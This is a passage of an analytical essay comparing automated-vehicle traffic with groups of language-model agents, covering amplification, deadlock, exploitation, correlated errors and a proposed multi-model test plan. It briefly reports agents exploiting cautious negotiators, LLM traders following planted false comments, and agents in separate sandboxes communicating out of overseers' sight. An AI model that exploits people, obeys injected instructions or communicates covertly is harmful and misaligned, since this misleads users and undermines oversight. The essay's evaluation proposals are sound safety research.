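The amplification lesson partly applies to language-model agents. Multiplying the members' gains to predict how a whole string will respond works only if the disturbance is measurable, each member of a fixed chain responds only to the one ahead, and those responses stay the same from day to day.

Supply chains come closest to meeting these conditions. Orders are numbers, each firm mainly sees its own customer's orders, and firms don't change suppliers every hour. Disturbances in text are harder to measure. A tester has to choose a proxy for their size, such as the share of facts that a rewrite loses, and another proxy may give a different gain.

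Many groups of agents don't form a fixed chain. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models over Networks* that agents on a network may join or leave during a task, and that different models may interpret the same message differently. In a market, every agent reacts to the same price at once, so their errors add up instead of multiplying from one agent to the next.

A stable response is the hardest condition to meet. In the supply-chain tests, language-model agents ordered in bursts, and their behaviour varied from run to run. Testers can still measure how much each agent enlarges a change. But they shouldn't multiply these measurements to predict how an untested chain will behave until tests on some mixed chains have confirmed that the method works.

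### Symmetry in yielding

Two equally cautious cars can get stuck because they choose at the same moment, without talking, and in matching positions. This lesson only partly applies to agents, because they can usually avoid all three conditions. One agent can write "you go first" to the other. In A2A, one agent delegates and the other does the work, so their positions differ. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies may choose differently.

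The lesson does apply when agents share something without exchanging messages. Two copies of a coding agent might each notice that the other is editing a file, withdraw, return and withdraw again. A random delay before returning would help them, as it helps cars.

Deadlock carries over more fully, because it doesn't depend on symmetry. Ghumare explains that, by default, an A2A agent that sends a request gets no answer until the task ends or needs input. If agent A is waiting for B, B for C, and C for A, and none will take on new work in the meantime, all three are stuck. The wait-for graph that Cheng and colleagues used for simulated cars would show the loop. It should be easier to draw for agents than for cars, since task records list who is waiting for whom and testers don't have to infer it from movement. But each company holds only its own records, so someone would have to combine all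 three sets.

### Exploiting known caution

The lesson that road users can exploit cautious cars also applies to language-model agents, probably more strongly. To exploit a cautious car, another road user has to recognise it, predict what it will do and be able to push in at little risk.

Recognition may be easier online. Since July 2026, every MCP request has carried the name and version of the software that sent it (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and an A2A card can name the organisation that provides the agent. Neither has to reveal which language model the agent uses, but a company may use only one, in which case its name could help identify the model.

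Language-model agents are also easier to predict than automated vehicles. Anyone can rent the model behind a rival's purchasing agent and rehearse a negotiation with it thousands of times, whereas a driver in Austin can't practise on a Waymo in private.

Pushing too hard is also less risky for a negotiating agent, which usually loses only the deal, than for a pedestrian, who risks a collision. This fits the experiments, in which some sellers' agents raised their prices after learning the buyer's budget.

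Users have better defences than taxi passengers do, however. They can have a program enforce their spending limits, and they can hide which company made their agent, whereas the sensors on a taxi's roof identify it.

### A stabilising minority

A few steady cars can smooth traffic because the drivers behind them have to follow. This lesson applies in part to language-model agents, in groups where the other agents similarly depend on the steady one.

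A supply chain is such a group. Suppose a retailer's agent orders the average of the last eight weeks' sales instead of matching each week's sales. If sales vary independently from week to week, its orders have one eighth of the variance of sales, and every supplier further up receives steadier orders. The agent needs spare stock to do this, as a smoothing car needs spare road ahead. If sales rise permanently by 10 units a week, its stock ends up 35 units lower, even with instant deliveries.

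Traders in a market don't have to follow one another, but a steady group that knows an asset's true value can still pull the price towards it. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As copies of a language model gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely at every step. This isn't surprising, because the models received a signal of the true value and the random traders ignored it.

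The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. This time, the price error grew as the models' share grew. With only language models trading, the average error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether they would follow bad instructions. The result still limits the traffic lesson, because a smoothing car needs to know only the speed of traffic, which it can measure itself, while a stabilising agent may depend on information that somebody else can falsify.

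### Harm from central coordination

The fleet-routing lesson applies where agents compete for something that can run out, such as restaurant tables, cheap seats or medical appointments. A selfish fleet gained by taking the space that other drivers' habits had left on the faster road. A company with thousands of booking agents could similarly take the convenient appointments before people who book by phone can. The lesson does not apply where nothing runs out, as when agents summarise public documents.

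None of the experiments with language models described so far included such an operator, so this conclusion rests on reasoning alone. Other people's agents can react within seconds, so they should undo a fixed strategy faster than drivers do. But an operator can change its strategy just as fast, and nobody counts agents across websites the way a city counts cars on a road.

Testers also can't assume that agents without a common operator are acting independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found that agents in separate sandboxes had communicated. Copies of one model may act alike even without communicating.

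### Whether variety helps or harms

When a whole fleet behaves alike, many cars can ask for help at once, as Waymo's did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire had cut power to about 30% of the city, and many traffic lights were dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting in the road.

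The habit of asking was harmless in one car and had worked in smaller power cuts. Suppose that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 60, there are 600 requests in the queue after half an hour, and a new one waits 15 minutes. (These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car.)

SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. It also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. This appears to be the figure that Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, describes as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, so some cars may have stopped more than once. Some robotaxis blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a centre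 for internet law, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

Uniformity also made the fault easier to fix, because Waymo could update every car and can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a power cut. But the update dealt with only one shared weakness. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymos stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, some out of power. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several got stuck on flooded streets in November and the company paused its service.

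Adding a second make of car can make a citywide stoppage much less likely, even if it doesn't reduce the average number of stuck vehicles. Suppose a city has 1,500 robotaxis, and each developer's software has a 1% chance per year of freezing its whole fleet. With one developer, there is a 1% chance that all 1,500 stop. With two equal fleets that fail independently, there is about a 2% chance that 750 stop and a 0.01% chance that all 1,500 do. The average is the same, but a total stoppage is a hundred times less likely, which matters if ambulances can get around 750 stalled cars but not 1,500.

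The benefit depends on the fleets failing independently, but language models from different developers often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

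More accurate models shared more of their errors. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 percentage points more often than two average models did, while having the same developer added only 2 points. On the larger leaderboard, the higher accuracy added 5 points and having the same developer added 7, so the developer can also matter.

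Ross and colleagues draw almost that conclusion from newer models. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. This part was more similar in pairs of more capable models, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. However, the models came from four developers with at most two models each, so at most three of the 21 pairs shared a developer, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

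The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. If N forecasters are equally good and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then averaging their forecasts is only as useful as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Different models can be just as repetitive. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors, so three of them count as about 1.2. (The paper gives 1.3, which is the limit for any number of models.)

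Buying agents from several developers does not guarantee variety. Training data may matter more than which company developed the agent. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that in some conditions rerunning one algorithm on the same data does little to stop the resulting models from failing together, and that only more data helps.

Variety is harmful when agents need a common convention, such as whether cars pull right or left, but it helps when a fault in one shared design would stop everybody. Cities and companies can avoid both problems by standardising the conventions and varying the parts that can fail. For example, robotaxi companies could all follow the same rule at dark traffic lights but rely on separate remote-assistance centres. For language models, this would mean using a common protocol and definition of "completed", but choosing models that tests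 show make different errors.

Ross and colleagues point out that each buyer gains by using the most capable model available, even if everyone would be better off with more variety. The owner of a car that smooths traffic has a similar problem.

### A test plan for five models

Suppose a tester wants to know how five models behave together. If a model can be combined with copies of itself, there are 15 pairs, 70 groups of four, and 5⁴ = 625 chains of four, where order matters. Testing every pair is practical, but the tester would need to sample the groups and chains.

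| | possible | to test | possible ones that include a given model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **pairs** | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| **groups of four** | 70 | 20 | 35 |
| **chains of four** | 625 | 29 | 369 |

Each pair of agents plays two kinds of game, one in which both must make the same choice and one in which they must make opposite choices. They play each game with and without a chance to talk first. If two models score lower together in the same-choice game than they do on average when each plays a copy of itself, their conventions conflict. If talking first removes the difference, a protocol may be enough to fix the problem.

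Of the 20 groups, five are uniform, ten have two copies each of two models, and five have four different models. Each group works on a shared task, such as the information exchange that Yadav and colleagues designed. The uniform groups show which failures also occur when a model works only with its own copies.

**Chains.** A small set of chains can still put every model in every position and next to every other model. Number the models 0 to 4, choose any two numbers a and b from that range (they can be equal), and build the chain

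a, b, a + b, a + 2b,

subtracting 5 from any result until it is below 5. For example, a = 1 and b = 2 give the chain 1, 2, 3, 0. The 25 choices of a and b give 25 chains, in which each model takes each position five times and directly follows every model, itself included, three times. One of these chains is uniform, so adding the other four uniform chains makes 29.

Each chain runs a simulated supply business. The first agent serves customers and orders from the second, the second orders from the third, and so on. The disturbance is customer demand, which swings between 6 and 14 units a week and repeats every eight weeks. An agent's gain is the size of the eight-week swing in its orders divided by the size of the swing in the orders (or sales) it receives.

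Twenty runs of 48 weeks would probably be enough for each chain. If an agent's orders also vary at random by about 3 units a week, 20 runs would measure its swing to within roughly 0.15 units, which is precise enough to tell a gain of 1.0 from one of 1.2. The 29 chains would require about 111,000 decisions by the models, compared with 2.4 million for all 625. A second set of runs would use steady demand, and a third would halve the swing to see whether the gain changes.

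As with strings of cars, a tester can use the uniform chains to predict how the mixed ones would behave if mixing only averaged the models. Suppose models 0, 1, 2 and 3 have average gains of 0.9, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0 among their own copies. The chain 1, 2, 3, 0 should then multiply the swing by 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.0 × 0.9 = 1.62. If the swing triples instead, the tester can look in the other chains for the pair of neighbours responsible.

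To find out which models are easy to exploit, the tester has each one negotiate with a fair partner and then with a program that demands more after every concession. The difference in price is what the model's caution costs its user. To find out which models exploit others, the tester repeats the swap test used for cars, pairing each model with one partner that always gives in and one that holds firm. To check whether the model responds to its partner's developer, each partner appears under one developer's name, under another's and under no name. With five models, two partners and three naming conditions, there are 30 combinations to test.

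**Shared information.** The market experiment by Ross and colleagues suggests another test, in which the tester gives the same false report first to every agent in a group and then, in a second run, to only one. Varied groups should cope better than uniform ones if their models make different errors.

When a developer updates one of the five models, the old results are out of date for a third of the pairs, half of the possible groups and 59% of the possible chains. In the sample of 29 chains, 16 or 17 are affected. The tester can save runs by starting with the updated model's five pairs and its uniform chain, then rerunning the other affected tests only if those results have changed. Because developers may not announce every change, the tester should also repeat a few of these runs regularly.

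### Who could run the tests

Developers could run most of this plan themselves by paying for access to one another's models, but so far they mostly test alone. Hammond and colleagues recommend evaluating how well models cooperate and how vulnerable they are to other agents, then studying how closely the tests match real use. A developer has an obvious reason to check whether its own model is easy to exploit, but much less reason to publish evidence that it exploits others.

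A university could run the plan with ordinary paid accounts, but it would be testing bare models. A company's purchasing agent also has private instructions, tools and spending limits, so two agents built on the same model could behave quite differently. To test the agents that people actually use, a tester would need companies to lend them. The tester could measure only their inputs and outputs, without examining their internal workings.

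The Agentic AI Foundation is well placed to organise the trial because it hosts both protocols and brings competitors together, as the organisers of the Dutch driving challenges did. But its members would in effect be evaluating their own agents, so an independent evaluator or a public agency should choose the chains and publish the results. Large buyers could help by refusing to connect an agent to their suppliers until its maker has entered it in the trial.
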